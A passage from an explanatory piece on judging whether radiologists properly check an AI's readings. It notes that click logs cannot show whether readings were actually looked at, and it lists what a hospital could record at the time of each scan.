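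Even a good check can fail. A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. They may have misunderstood the readings or barely looked at them, but the software recorded only clicks, so it can't show which. Once people know that a supervisor grades them by clicks, more of them may click without looking. A hospital could test for this by occasionally planting an error that the required check should reveal.

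### What to record at the time

Nobody can apply this standard fairly from memory, because people who know about the bleed will tend to remember the mark as more obvious than it was. Ferrario and colleagues' checklist for human-AI teams includes how the person uses the AI, what happens when they disagree, and which version of the system is running. To judge the checks in a single case, a hospital would need to record at least the following before anyone knows the outcome:

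- the radiologist's first reading, and how sure they were of it
- the AI's answer, its stated confidence, and the version of the system
- what the radiologist could see on the screen and knew about the patient
- the rule in force, including which checks it required for this kind of scan
- which checks the radiologist made, when, and what each one showed
- the reason for any check they skipped, and for the final decision if they and the AI disagreed
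- how much time they had and how many other scans were waiting

The software can collect most of this automatically. Recording the reasons takes longer, so a hospital might ask for them only in disagreements, at 30 seconds each. That would add about two and a quarter hours per 1,000 scans. A hospital has most reason to leave out the last item, because it may show that the radiologist had no time to make the checks that the rule required.
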